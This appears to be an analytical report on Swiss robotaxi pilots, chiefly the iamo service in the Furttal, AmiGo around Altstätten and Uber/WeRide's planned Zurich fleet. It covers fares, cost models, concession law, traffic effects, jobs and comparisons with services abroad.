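KIRA, a German trial of automated on-demand rides in and around Darmstadt, has run for longer hours, from 8:30 to 18:00, since spring 2026, according to ioki's *Autonomous KIRA shuttles run longer and serve new locations* (2026). Similar hours in the Furttal would more than double the cars' time on the road and reach at least some commuters on their way home. They would also require more safety drivers, which may be why the organisers started with shorter hours, though they have not given a reason.

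### Who can use the cars, and who cannot

Children under 12 must ride with an adult, so working parents can't use the afternoon service to send them to sports or music lessons alone.

Passengers book through the app, and neither the press reports nor the project's announcements mention a phone number for bookings. Anyone without a smartphone therefore needs someone else to order the car. This affects older people most, although a daytime service between villages could help those who no longer drive.

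The organisers held events to introduce older residents to the technology, and people of all ages have downloaded the app, according to Head Topics. The project has not broken down the rides by age, so it is unknown how many older people have ridden since.

There is even less public information for wheelchair users. The partners have not announced a ramp or a space for an occupied wheelchair in the Ariyas, which are basically ordinary cars with all passengers seated in the back. A person who can move onto the seat may be able to bring a folding wheelchair if somebody stows it. The safety driver could in principle do that, but a driverless vehicle would have no staff on board to give this help, which some passengers depend on.

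### What the researchers are asking

A research project that began in March 2026, half a year before the opening, may help explain why so many registered people stay away, which can't be determined from ride counts alone. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which includes ITAS, and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) run the project. The accident-prevention foundation of the insurer AXA contributes its knowledge of road safety.

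The first survey started on 2 March. Swiss Transit Lab announced in *Forschung im Reallabor* (2026) that the survey would go to up to 20,000 residents of seven municipalities, and ITAS later put the number at about 18,000. All seven municipalities are in the canton of Zurich. The survey leaves out Würenlos and Killwangen, the two Aargau municipalities where the cars have driven during tests.

In the survey, the researchers ask people whether they are interested in automated shuttles, whether they have the transport they need in daily life, and how they usually travel. They also ask about worries such as having no control over the vehicle and not knowing what happens to personal data. In addition to the survey, they use focus groups, data from the cars' operation, and interviews, including some with transport companies, municipal officials and civil society groups. At ZHAW, one research group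 analyses safety-critical events, and another studies how people perceive the cars and behave around them.

In this panel study, the researchers plan to survey the same population repeatedly over several years. They can then see whether somebody who distrusted the cars in March 2026 has changed their mind, or whether a household has begun to leave its own car at home. The first round came before the public could ride, so it provides a baseline, though an imperfect one, because the Ariyas had been on the valley's roads since August 2025 and many residents had presumably encountered one in traffic.

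With so few rides, the service's effect may be hard to measure with the panel. Suppose a fifth of the 18,000 people answered and 100 residents rode in the first month. If those riders were as likely to answer as anyone else, the panel would include about 20 of them. That is enough for interviews but too few for reliable statistics on how riding changes people's habits. The study also needs a way to separate the effect of three cars from other changes in the valley over several years, such as new bus timetables or fuel prices. The announcements do not mention a comparison group outside the Furttal.

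No results have appeared yet. The nearest evidence is a different KIT study of automated minibuses in Mannheim and Friedrichshafen, with more than 1,600 passengers. KIT's *Improving Local Transport with Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) concluded that these minibuses can improve local transport and reduce car trips, especially for people in rural areas with few buses. KIRA's users rated their satisfaction with it 4.8 out of 5 after about a year, according to WNOZ's *Ein Jahr selbstfahrende Autos*.

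Both results come largely from people who chose to take part. KIRA had approved about 4,200 test users by then, and people who distrust self-driving cars are unlikely to apply. The first iamo passengers, who praised its calm driving, had also chosen to take part. The Furttal survey goes to people whether or not they want to ride, so it can include sceptics if they reply.

### Bus prices for a taxi-like trip

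An iamo ride costs CHF 4.70 plus 38 centimes per kilometre. Zurich has no single taxi tariff, but the trade association recommends a basic charge of CHF 6 plus CHF 3.80 to 4 per kilometre, Corriere del Ticino reported, citing the *Tages-Anzeiger*. The recommended taxi rate per kilometre is at least ten times iamo's.

| Trip | iamo | Taxi, recommended tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | CHF 5.46 | CHF 13.60 to 14.00 |
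| 4 km | CHF 6.22 | CHF 21.20 to 22.00 |
| 8 km | CHF 7.74 | CHF 36.40 to 38.00 |

Corriere del Ticino puts the 8 km robotaxi trip at about 9 francs and concludes that a taxi costs four times as much. At the published tariff, however, 9 francs would cover more than 11 km, and a taxi costs nearly five times as much as the robotaxi for 8 km. Slow traffic can make the taxi even more expensive. The tariff is per ride, but it is unclear from the reports whether three people travelling together pay once or three times.

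The organisers based the fare on public transport prices, which Corriere del Ticino links to the service being a pilot project. This fits the project's aim of complementing buses and trains, since a trial at taxi prices would mostly measure demand for taxis in the Furttal.

Public transport passes are not valid, including the general travelcard, which covers most Swiss trains and buses. Watson explained that this is because the pilot is not part of the public transport system. If it accepted passes, the project would have to negotiate a share of the pass revenue, which is a lot of work for a service with three cars.

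The fare is less attractive than it looks beside a taxi, because travelcards are not valid on the robotaxi. A travelcard holder pays nothing extra for the bus but CHF 6.22 for 4 km by robotaxi, so the people who use public transport most have the least financial reason to try the service. Car owners will probably compare the fare with the cost of fuel or electricity for the trip, which is also lower. The bookings so far show how many people will pay a supplement for an afternoon ride. They would probably be higher if passes were valid, but nobody can tell by how much.

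### Eleven million francs

The whole project costs just under CHF 11 million, Mauelshagen told Keystone-SDA. It has run since late 2024 and may last up to five years.

| Contributor | CHF million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SBB | 5.0 | 47% |
| Canton of Zurich | 3.8 | 36% |
| Canton of Aargau | 1.9 | 18% |
| Total | 10.7 | |

Zurich describes its contribution as start-up funding. Aargau's money was to flow from 2026, according to Swissinfo.

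Most of the spending has no direct link to the 100 rides taken in the first month. The budget also has to cover the long preparation before the opening and the introduction of minibuses. Dividing it by those rides gives CHF 107,000 per ride, which is a misleading measure of what a ride costs.

The cost per ride also depends mainly on when it is calculated. The permit runs until 30 November 2029, 1,159 days after the opening. At three rides a day, the project would provide about 3,500 rides by then, at roughly CHF 3,100 each. At 20 rides a day, it would provide about 23,000, at CHF 460 each. The budget is the same in both cases, and neither figure measures what a ride would cost once the development work is done.

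The partners are mostly paying for knowledge. If the trial shows that such a service can work, other valleys can use the findings without paying for all of them again, and if it shows that hardly anyone wants the service, that could also save money elsewhere. Whether the 11 million is a reasonable price depends on how much the partners learn, and the ride count is only one part of that.

Automated driving trials are expensive elsewhere too. In Hamburg, the ALIKE project originally had a budget of €52 million for two fleets of ten vehicles, with half the money coming from the federal government, according to dpa-AFX's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* (2026). That is €2.6 million per vehicle, compared with about CHF 3.6 million for each of the three Ariyas. The comparison is loose because the Swiss budget also covers the planned minibuses.

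### A simple model of one ride

When the canton and SBB announced the pilot, Swissinfo reported that they expected automated services could run cost-effectively, especially in rural areas and suburbs. SRF's test-ride report, published by Swissinfo, treats this as an open question. The partners have not published the running costs of an iamo car, but a rough model can show what cost-effectiveness depends on.

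The cost per passenger is the cost of keeping one car in service for an hour, divided by the number of passengers it carries in that hour:

cost per passenger = (S/k + H + V) / p

Here S is a supervisor's hourly cost and k is the number of cars each supervisor watches. H is the hourly cost per car of staff who handle breakdowns and help passengers, V is the hourly cost of the vehicle, and p is the number of passengers each car carries per hour.

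The values below are round assumptions for Switzerland, not figures from the project:

- An hour of staff time costs CHF 60, including social contributions and paid breaks.
- A driverless fleet needs one person for breakdowns and passenger support for every four cars, which adds CHF 15 per car-hour. With a safety driver on board, this cost disappears.
- Each car costs CHF 80,000 a year for depreciation, software, insurance and map updates, plus CHF 5 an hour for electricity, tyres and cleaning.

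A car costs less per hour if it runs longer each day, because its annual cost of CHF 80,000 is spread over more hours. At four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year, the total cost is about CHF 60 an hour. At 16 hours a day, it falls to just under CHF 20.

With a safety driver and a four-hour day, an Ariya would cost about CHF 120 an hour. Three would cost CHF 1,440 an afternoon, or about CHF 520 per ride at an average of 2.8 rides. A single car could have handled an ordinary afternoon for about CHF 170 per ride, but the project would have collected less driving data. If the month's 100 rides averaged 4 km, they would have brought in about CHF 620 in fares, while the safety drivers alone would have cost CHF 21,600.

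A regular service running 16 hours a day would be a fairer test of the idea. The vehicle cost in the table is rounded to CHF 20 an hour.

| Supervision | Cost per car-hour | Per passenger at 0.25 an hour | At 1 an hour | At 3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in each car | CHF 80 | CHF 320 | CHF 80 | CHF 27 |
| One operator per car | CHF 95 | CHF 380 | CHF 95 | CHF 32 |
| One operator for two cars | CHF 65 | CHF 260 | CHF 65 | CHF 22 |
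| One operator for four cars | CHF 50 | CHF 200 | CHF 50 | CHF 17 |
| One operator for ten cars | CHF 41 | CHF 164 | CHF 41 | CHF 14 |

Carrying more passengers lowers the cost per passenger more than removing the safety drivers does. Going from one passenger an hour to three cuts it by 67%, while replacing the safety drivers with one operator for every four cars, the most that FEDRO's plan for the Furttal allows, cuts it by 38%. Even with no supervision, each car would cost CHF 35 an hour, or about CHF 150 per ride at the present 0.23 rides per car-hour.

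Supervision matters more when a robotaxi is compared with an ordinary dial-a-ride car. The ordinary car would cost CHF 70 an hour, 60 for the driver and 10 for the vehicle, which is less than an automated car with a safety driver or with its own operator. Automation saves money only when each operator watches at least two cars. The saving also depends on the price of the technology. If an automated car cost CHF 160,000 a year instead of 80,000, a robotaxi with one operator for four cars would cost about CHF 64 an hour, only slightly less than the ordinary car with its driver.

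### Compared with a nearly empty bus

The ridership below which a robotaxi becomes cheaper than a bus is a practical question in the canton of Zurich, where three members of the cantonal parliament asked for better service outside the cities in November 2025. According to Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Postulat (ÖV-Offensive in nicht-urbanen Räumen)* (2026), they want every place with more than 300 residents, jobs or training places to have an hourly connection, with at least 12 runs a day in each direction.

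In a village that just qualifies, the bus is on the road for eight hours a day if each of the 24 daily runs lasts 20 minutes. At an assumed CHF 150 an hour for the bus and its driver, that costs CHF 1,200 a day. One robotaxi on call for 16 hours costs CHF 1,280 with a safety driver, but CHF 800 if one operator supervises four cars.

| Passengers per day | Bus | One robotaxi | Two robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
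| 20 | CHF 60 each | CHF 40 each | CHF 80 each |
| 40 | CHF 30 each | CHF 20 each | CHF 40 each |
| 60 | CHF 20 each | CHF 13 each, if one car is enough | CHF 27 each |

Once operators can watch several cars each, whether the robotaxi is cheaper than the bus therefore depends on how many passengers one car can carry in an hour. If one car is enough, it is a third cheaper than the bus, but the bus is cheaper if the village needs a second car all day.

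A car reaches its limit when many passengers arrive at once. A 4 km trip takes eight minutes, the empty drive back takes another eight, and passengers need a few minutes to get in and out, so one car can make about three trips an hour. That is easily enough for forty passengers spread evenly over 16 hours. But if ten people get off the same train, the bus can take them all together, while a car with three passenger seats has to make four trips, and the last person waits about an hour. Such peaks could force the organisers to keep a second or third car ready for a few busy hours, even if it is idle the rest of the day.

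Pooling helps only when people want to travel in roughly the same direction at about the same time. With fewer than three rides in an afternoon, the software has almost no trips to combine. The planned minibuses would need fewer trips to carry the passengers from a full train, but they would have more empty seats in quiet hours. Their main economic advantage over the Ariyas is that the organisers intend to run them without staff on board.

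The table leaves out one cost advantage of the bus. If the bus would run anyway, perhaps for schoolchildren, taking one more passenger costs almost nothing. Robotaxis save money only if they replace bus runs or make new ones unnecessary. If the canton keeps the bus and adds robotaxis, it pays for both, but it may still get a better service for the money, since passengers no longer have to wait up to an hour for the next departure.

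Some existing services cost far more than a lightly used bus. In 2023, Kanton Zürich expected to pay an average of about CHF 120 per trip for replacement transport for people with disabilities where public transport is not yet accessible to them. It budgeted at most CHF 4 million a year, enough for about 33,000 trips. A robotaxi with one operator for four cars would cost less per trip if it carried one passenger every two hours. But many of these passengers need an accessible vehicle and somebody to help them board, and adding an attendant at CHF 60 an hour would more than double the car's hourly cost.

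### Could fares cover it?

At today's fare, the service almost certainly could not cover its costs. A passenger who travels 4 km pays CHF 6.22, so a car that costs CHF 50 an hour would need about eight paying passengers an hour. With three seats and about three trips an hour, it could carry nine only if every trip were full. SBB similarly found that the Zug shuttle would have needed more paying passengers per trip than it was allowed to carry.

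At taxi prices, the same car would cover its costs with two or three 4 km rides an hour. That is difficult in a group of villages but seems easier in a city, where the next passenger is usually closer.

A robotaxi service at bus prices would need a subsidy, as rural buses generally do, so the useful comparison for the cantons is the subsidy per passenger. If both charged the same fare and one car were enough, the robotaxi would need about CHF 14 per passenger in the village with 40 passengers a day, and the bus about CHF 24. With the safety driver still on board, the robotaxi would need about CHF 26.

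## Should robotaxis in Switzerland be public transport or private taxis?

PostBus and several cantons want robotaxis to fill gaps in rural public transport, while Uber and WeRide want to run them as a business in Zurich. So far the rural projects have the better case, because they are meant for places and times with few buses. A commercial fleet in a city with good trams would probably add traffic. But the city of Zurich has little power to keep such a fleet out, since the federal government and the canton make the main decisions.

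| | iamo | AmiGo | Uber and WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Furttal | rural eastern Switzerland | Zurich region |
| Run by | Swiss Transit Lab, with two cantons and SBB | PostBus | Uber, with the Zurich company Rydera managing the fleet |
| Driving system | WeRide | Baidu's Apollo Go | WeRide |
| Federal trial permit | since November 2025 | since May 2026 | no application by 16 October 2026 |
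| Passengers | since 28 September 2026 | planned from 2027 | planned for 2026, now delayed |

### AmiGo: robotaxis where buses are rare

AmiGo covers 80 square kilometres around Altstätten in the cantons of St Gallen, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. The area is rural and has poor public transport, according to La Télé's *CarPostal autorisée à lancer des taxis autonomes en Suisse orientale* (2026). The permit runs until 30 June 2029. The service starts with five Apollo RT6 cars, and PostBus may add 20 more. According to ASTRA, the cars are to serve fixed stops in 16 municipalities on 610 km of roads. The RT6 has four seats, but press reports put its capacity at three or four passengers, perhaps because the safety driver occupies one seat for now.

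PostBus expects to start regular service in 2027 with up to 25 cars and no safety drivers, according to Swissinfo's *Selbstfahrende öV-Taxis der Post fahren in der Ostschweiz*. That schedule is ambitious because the cars began driving themselves in June 2026 and PostBus, like the Furttal partners, has to prove that they can drive without human help. The Ariyas in the Furttal had been on the road for 13 months when they took their first passengers, and they still carry safety drivers. If PostBus needs longer than planned, it will face the same choice as the Furttal partners between opening late and opening with safety drivers.

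Swissinfo's *Ostschweizer Kantone erhoffen sich viel vom selbstfahrenden öV-Taxi*, a Keystone-SDA report from May 2026, gives the cantons' reasons for supporting AmiGo. In Appenzell Ausserrhoden, public transport has a market share of only 14%. The cantonal government puts this down partly to the many scattered farms and hamlets, which trains and buses hardly reach. On some bus lines, fares cover less than 30% of the costs, and public money pays the rest. The government hopes for vehicles that are fuller and cost less to run.

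PostBus promises that AmiGo will not replace its rural lines. It wants to offer rides mainly at off-peak times in places that have no service then, and to keep running its PubliCar dial-a-ride buses. But Patrick Ruggli, who heads St Gallen's public transport office, could not rule out that the canton would stop ordering some bus lines that recover very little of their cost, and that robotaxis might replace them.

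Ruggli's answer matters more because the cantons decide which loss-making lines to order. Replacing a bus isn't necessarily bad for passengers, since somebody who now waits an hour for the next one may well prefer a car on call, as long as enough cars are free when a train arrives. But the canton has not promised that AmiGo will only add to the existing service, although residents may hear that it does.

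Ruggli also doubts that AmiGo will noticeably raise public transport's market share in St Gallen, which is about 20%, compared with 25% nationally. The size of the fleet supports his view. If each of the 25 cars made three trips an hour for 16 hours a day, they would provide 1,200 trips a day in a canton of more than half a million people. But he expects some people to leave their car at home for the short trip to or from a station.

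### Uber and WeRide in Zurich

Uber and WeRide announced in June 2026 that they would start a commercial robotaxi service in the Zurich region that year. SRF reported that passengers would book through the Uber app and that the cars would later run without drivers. At first, a trained person would ride along, according to Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich*.

The companies hoped to make Zurich the first Swiss region where people could book a self-driving taxi by app, but iamo offered this first. According to cash.ch's *Das Zürcher Robotaxi von Uber verzögert sich*, FEDRO had still not received an application on 16 October, which made a start in 2026 impossible. No application had become public by early December. Uber's reasons for the delay are not known.

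Swissinfo overstated the case when it called WeRide's existing authorisation for the Furttal a decisive competitive advantage. ASTRA lists that permit under Swiss Transit Lab, the two cantons and SBB, and it does not cover the city of Zurich, so Uber and WeRide need a permit of their own. In Zurich, WeRide can still draw on its experience with Swiss traffic rules and the software changes it made for the Furttal.

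A trial permit is also the only quick way to start operating, because the canton does not have to assess applications for a regular service until March 2028. But a trial has to produce new findings, so Uber would have to show what the public would learn from a commercial taxi service. Testing robotaxis in city traffic could be enough, since Swissinfo lists driving confidently in dense city traffic among the abilities they have yet to demonstrate.

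Waymo may also launch a robotaxi service in Switzerland. Kotas (2026) reported in *Robotaxi-Firma Waymo meldet Niederlassung in Zürich an* that the company registered a branch in Zurich in August 2026, but that it was unclear when its robotaxis would appear on Swiss roads. The registration is weak evidence that a service is coming, since Waymo could also use the branch to employ engineers.

### Why a public robotaxi can count as a taxi

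A trial permit from FEDRO determines whether a car may drive itself. The rules for carrying paying passengers are separate and depend more on the number of seats than on who owns the car.

The Swiss federal government has a monopoly on carrying passengers regularly and commercially, and grants transport companies this right through concessions. The *Leitfaden zu On-Demand-Angeboten* (2023), published by the Federal Office of Transport (BAV in German), explains how this works for shared on-demand rides. A service is regular if it makes more than two trips between the same places within 15 days. A regular service generally needs a concession if it connects a settlement of at least 100 residents with the wider public transport network. Almost any on-demand service in an inhabited area meets both conditions.

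However, vehicles for up to nine people, including the driver, are exempt from the federal monopoly. The Ariyas and the RT6 are far below this limit, so iamo and AmiGo are exempt by default, as taxis are, even though public bodies pay for the two services. The planned iamo minibuses could fall under the monopoly, depending on how many seats they have.

Despite the exemption for small vehicles, BAV can require a concession if their service resembles existing bus or train connections in function and capacity and is aimed at the same passengers. This is mainly to stop companies from using smaller vehicles to avoid the concession rules. It can also help a public service, because a concession allows the authorities to order and pay for the service like an ordinary bus line, which they could not do for a taxi.

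A concession normally lasts ten years and comes with duties:

- The service must complement transport that already receives public money, and must not compete with it. BAV hears the affected cantons, transport companies and regional fare networks before it decides.
- BAV checks the vehicles, and federal law on working hours in public transport applies to the staff.
- People with disabilities must in principle be able to use the service without help. If that would be disproportionately expensive, the company has to offer a suitable alternative, usually help from staff.

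The last duty is a problem for robotaxis because BAV expected that most on-demand services would at first need staff to help passengers board, and a driverless car has none. PostBus and Swiss Transit Lab would need vehicles with automatic ramps, an attendant, or a second, staffed service for passengers who need help. Each option would reduce the savings from removing the safety driver.

Taxis are regulated more lightly than public transport. They need no federal concession, may compete with buses, and must follow the canton's rules. Unless the canton requires more, their only obligation to passengers with disabilities is to observe the general ban on discrimination. Taxi drivers need a special permit to carry passengers professionally, which involves extra tests and stricter medical requirements. A safety driver in an Uber robotaxi would presumably need one too, but the requirement would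 not apply to anyone once the car operates without a driver on board.

An Uber robotaxi that carries one customer from door to door would most likely count as a taxi or a similar private service and come under cantonal rules. If Uber offered cheap shared rides between stops along a tram line, BAV could argue that it was running public transport without a concession. No case has tested how this distinction applies to robotaxis.

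### What the city of Zurich can forbid

Zurich has no right to ban driving on all its roads, according to Swissinfo's *Parlament will Gegenvorschlag zu Initiative für autofreies Zürich*. The Federal Supreme Court therefore declared invalid an initiative for a car-free city, which the youth wing of the Social Democrats had launched in 2020. The city has more freedom on municipal roads, where it can, for instance, keep through traffic out of residential areas. Such a rule would stop robotaxis from using these streets as a short cut, but it would apply to every other car too.

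A city ban on only robotaxis would have a weaker legal basis, because FEDRO and the canton make the decisions and the city cannot veto a regular service.

The city does control some things that would make a robotaxi service more attractive. Public transport stops are reserved for line services, and anyone else needs consent from the owner, which is usually the canton or the municipality, and at some stations SBB. Bus lanes are also reserved for line buses, unless the cantonal or municipal authorities open them to other vehicles, as they often do for taxis. iamo should have little trouble getting access to stops because the cantons and SBB are among its partners, while Uber would have to ask for consent, which Zurich could refuse.

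A pending initiative in Zurich could make the difference between the two models much more important. Its supporters want the city to admit only unavoidable motor traffic, including public transport, emergency vehicles, businesses, shift workers and people with limited mobility. In July 2026, the city parliament voted 70 to 45 for a counter-proposal that focuses on municipal roads. The city government still has to draft the details, and voters will then decide on both proposals. If the initiative passed, a robotaxi that counted as public transport could keep driving in places where a private one might not be allowed.

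The canton has more say than the city, and is more favourable. In September 2026, Zurich's cantonal government added automated driving to its structure plan (Arianna, 2026, *Zürcher Regierungsrat nimmt automatisiertes Fahren in kantonalen Richtplan auf*). A structure plan sets out how a canton wants settlements and transport to develop. It binds the authorities but does not license any service. The plan could still matter to Uber, because the canton can refuse an operating area if the service does not fit its transport planning. A plan that assigns robotaxis to the outskirts would give the canton a reason to turn down a large fleet in the centre, while a general endorsement would make a refusal harder.

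### The motion against robotaxis

In mid-October 2026, the Social Democrats (SP), the Alternative List (AL) and the Greens in Zurich's city parliament asked the city government to block robotaxis. They fear more traffic and serious safety risks, according to Pejakovic's *Linke Stadtzürcher Parteien wollen Robotaxis stoppen* (2026). If the city cannot keep the cars out, the parties want strict conditions. They also object to international technology companies using Zurich, with its complicated traffic, as a test laboratory, finanzen.ch's *Uber-Aktie leichter* (2026) reported. Parliament was due to debate the motion at one of its next meetings, and no vote had been reported by early December.

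The same parliament took the opposite view in February 2022, when it voted 89 to 22 for a proposal by the Liberals (FDP) to set up test routes for self-driving vehicles in the city, according to Tages-Anzeiger's *Teststrecke in Zürich gefordert*. With so few votes against, the Social Democrats, then the largest party, can hardly have opposed it as a group. But the proposal was quite different from Uber's plan to sell rides across a wide area. Hans Dellenbach of the FDP had in mind a route such as the one from Bucheggplatz to the ETH campus on the Hönggerberg.

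Dellenbach argued that self-driving vehicles would cause fewer accidents and traffic jams. Markus Knauss of the Greens replied that the vehicles should first be proven on test sites, and that the people of Zurich should not be guinea pigs for the car industry. He also thought self-driving cars would not help the environment as long as people used them for individual trips.

Neither side has good Swiss evidence on safety, because the Furttal cars have driven far too little to provide any. Waymo's record in America is weak evidence of how safe a different company's cars would be among Zurich's trams and bicycles.

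Knauss's test sites would not be enough either. A company can repeatedly send a dummy pedestrian or a cyclist across a closed site, but it will not encounter the motorist who waves a robotaxi into a roundabout, or the woman who stands at the kerb looking at her phone. Robotaxis have to meet such people on public roads at some point, so it is more useful to ask which roads they should start on. The Furttal partners sensibly plan to start in the quieter west of the valley and move towards Regensdorf. Zurich could ask Uber to do the same and show a record on simpler streets before the cars enter the centre.

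The objection to being a test laboratory is partly about who benefits. In the Furttal, public bodies help set the trial's goals, and KIT and ZHAW are studying it. In Zurich, Uber and WeRide would choose where and when to offer rides, mainly based on where customers pay. FEDRO could reduce this difference, since the organisers of any trial must give it all their data and write a final report. The parties could make further reporting one of their strict conditions, such as monthly figures on interventions and empty trips.

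### Would robotaxis add traffic?

Whether a robotaxi adds traffic depends on how far it drives empty and how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. The following examples all assume a 4 km ride, after which the car drives 2 km empty to its next customer.

| Ride | Robotaxi drives | Other car traffic avoided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger, instead of the tram | 6 km | 0 km | +6 km |
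| One passenger, instead of driving their own car | 6 km | 4 km | +2 km |
| One passenger, instead of a taxi with a driver | 6 km | 6 km | 0 km |
| Two passengers with separate bookings, instead of driving two cars | 6 km | 8 km | −2 km |
| One passenger to the station, then the train, instead of driving 20 km | 6 km | 20 km | −14 km |

The parties' fear is reasonable for a service like Uber's. A robotaxi that carries passengers one at a time adds traffic even if they would all have driven the same route in their own cars, because it also drives empty between rides. In Zurich, many would otherwise have taken a tram, walked or cycled, so their whole trip is extra traffic. A fleet that only replaced Uber's current rides with human drivers would not add traffic. But driverless cars would have to be cheaper to make business sense, and lower fares would attract new customers.

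The saving is biggest in the last example, where the robotaxi brings somebody to a train they would not otherwise have taken. One such ride offsets more than two that replace a tram. If all riders belonged to one of these two groups, traffic would fall once more than 30% of them had switched from a long drive to the train. SBB has this use in mind for iamo, and Ruggli hopes for it in St Gallen.

This is still only a hope, because iamo's afternoon hours miss most commuters and its roughly 100 rides in the first month were too few for much sharing. If these rides were typical 4 km trips with 2 km of empty driving, they added up to about 600 km of traffic in a month, some of it new. That is too little for people in the valley to notice, but it doesn't show that the model works. To test that, the panel study would have to ask riders how they would have travelled without the service, and whether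 they took a train before or after the ride.

A public robotaxi can also add traffic when it replaces a bus. A village bus that makes 24 runs of 10 km a day drives 240 km. If 40 people a day each took a robotaxi for 4 km instead, and the car drove back empty each time, it would drive 320 km. Residents might still prefer the robotaxi, because a car takes up less road than a bus and makes less noise.

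How much all this matters depends on the size of the fleet. If AmiGo's 25 cars each drove 200 km a day, they would cover 5,000 km in total and pass along an average stretch of their 610 km of road about eight times a day. A city fleet of 500 cars, at the same distance per car, would drive 100,000 km a day, a third of it empty under the assumption above and much of it on streets that are already full. For Zurich, limiting the number of cars or how far they may drive empty in the centre would therefore address the traffic problem more directly than safety conditions.

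### Taxi drivers and bus drivers

Taxi drivers in eastern Switzerland disagree about whether AmiGo threatens them. PostBus says it does not want to compete with taxis, although it will base its fares on public transport prices, which are well below taxi fares. According to Swissinfo, Alija Selman of Blitz Taxi in Heiden told Keystone-SDA that any new service means more competition, but was more worried about pressure on fares from app-based services. A driver at Rheintal Taxi in the Altstätten area expected little effect because he didn't think people would like getting into a car without a driver.

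Thomas Zerner, a board member of the St Gallen taxi association, thought PostBus would enter the taxi market, intentionally or not, if it ended up taking passengers to their front door. Or AmiGo might get people in the countryside to travel more in general, which might benefit taxis. The second outcome is more likely for now because the permit only allows the cars to serve defined stops, so a passenger with heavy shopping or a bad knee still has a reason to call a taxi.

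Bus companies worry most about finding enough staff. Ruggli said that transport companies were having more and more trouble recruiting qualified people, and that automation might help, first with cars and later with buses. AmiGo's early phases will not relieve this shortage, because they need one person for every car, either at the wheel or in the control centre. Swissinfo's report on a test ride, *In Altstätten SG gehören Robotaxis bereits zum Strassenbild*, describes PostBus's plan to reduce the number of operators step by step. With one operator for every four cars, the full fleet of 25 would need seven operators at a time, plus more people to deal with breakdowns.

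Nobody drives these routes at off-peak times today, so those seven would not be replacing 25 drivers. If AmiGo only adds service, as PostBus promises, it creates jobs. If St Gallen withdraws bus lines, bus drivers lose some work, though with drivers in short supply, most could probably move to another line.

Uber's plan is different, because a driverless fleet would compete for rides with people who already earn money driving its customers around Zurich. The shortage of bus drivers does not justify this competition, and Selman's complaint about falling fares suggests that taxi drivers already face too much of it. Some could retrain as operators, who must work in Switzerland, but a fleet with one operator for every four cars needs far fewer people than one with a driver in each car.

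### Chinese technology in both models

All three projects use driving systems from Chinese companies. WeRide supplies iamo and Uber's Zurich plan, and Baidu supplies AmiGo, so choosing the public transport model would not make Switzerland less dependent on Chinese suppliers. The three Zurich parties criticized international technology companies in general, and their objection to being a test laboratory would apply equally to Waymo.

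It is reasonable to ask how robotaxis handle data, because they constantly film the street, including people who never agreed to ride in one. Masking faces and number plates, as WeRide does on its minibus, would not settle where the company keeps the recordings, who can open them, or whether it also uses them to build detailed maps of Swiss roads.

Bookings show who travelled where and when. In the Furttal they go through the app of the German company ioki, whereas Uber would collect them itself. With so few passengers and such small villages, even records without names could reveal who made a trip. For example, somebody who rides every Tuesday from the same stop in Hüttikon to a doctor in Otelfingen is easy to identify.

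A supplier can also stop improving its software. Swiss Transit Lab's bus in Schaffhausen stopped improving after the Finnish company sensible4 went bankrupt, and a trade dispute or an export restriction could likewise stop WeRide's or Baidu's software updates. Public bodies that pay for a trial can insist on data storage in Switzerland, outside audits and continued support before they sign a contract. The city of Zurich would not be a party to any contract between Uber and WeRide, so it would have to rely on FEDRO and the canton to set such terms.

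## How does the Furttal service compare with robotaxis abroad?

Like most other European robotaxi services, the Furttal pilot still has a safety driver in every car. It is unusual in being rural, run by public bodies and open to anyone who registers. WeRide's cars already carry passengers with nobody else on board in Guangzhou and parts of Abu Dhabi, so the limits of the company's technology alone can't explain the safety driver in Otelfingen. Europe is behind America and China partly because its regulators are cautious, but in Switzerland the lack of a domestic developer, money and customers probably mattered more.

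### Eight services side by side

| Service | As of | Safety driver | Fare | Who can book | Fleet and area, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furttal, iamo | November 2026 | yes | CHF 4.70 plus 0.38 per km | anyone who registers | 3 cars, just under 100 stops |
| Zagreb, Verne with Pony.ai | September 2026 | yes, except on invited test rides | paid | anyone, by app | about 90 km² |
| London, Wayve with Uber | September 2026 | yes | normal Uber fare | any Uber customer, if matched | 15 authorised cars, all London except airports |
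| Munich, Momenta with Uber | late 2026 | yes | free | selected Uber customers | north of the city |
| Hamburg, MOIA | July 2026 | yes | free | preregistered residents | up to 5 vans, about 10 km² |
| Abu Dhabi, WeRide with Uber | February 2026 | only in some areas | paid | any Uber customer | about 70% of the city's core areas |
| San Francisco, Waymo | late 2026 | no | paid | anyone, by app | one of ten cities with over 500,000 paid rides a week in total (March) |
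| Guangzhou, WeRide | October 2025 | no | paid | anyone, by app | over 300 cars, over 150 km² |

Zagreb is the European city closest to having a driverless service. The Croatian company Verne has sold rides there since April 2026, in cars with a driving system from China's Pony.ai. *Robotaxi in Zagreb* lists the service hours as 7:00 to 21:00 and calls the cars driverless, although an operator rides along. Uber customers have been able to order them since August, as Popa (2026) reported in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*.

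In September, Verne and Pony.ai began giving invited passengers rides in Zagreb with nobody at the wheel, on a 22 km route between Verne's headquarters and the airport, according to the companies' release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026). The public can't book these rides, as the Croatian business weekly Lider reported in *Rimčev Verne i Pony.ai prvi u Europi voze bez vozača*.

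London's service is open to more people than the Furttal's, but it has very few cars for the size of the city. Anyone who orders one of three ordinary Uber ride types may get a car with technology from the British company Wayve, and can switch to a human-driven one before it arrives, according to Wayve (2026). Uber spoke of dozens of cars, but at the launch on 3 September the two companies had safety authorisation for only 15, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Two days earlier, the operator briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration.

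The two German services are more restrictive. In Munich, Uber customers sign up on a list, and some get a free ride between fixed stops, cash.ch reported. Hamburg's service is the most like iamo, because passengers share vans between designated stops. MOIA, the Volkswagen subsidiary that runs it, had several thousand people on its waiting list by July, according to *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026). That list is weak evidence of what people would pay, because the rides are free. The Furttal service provided only 100 rides in its first month, all of them paid.

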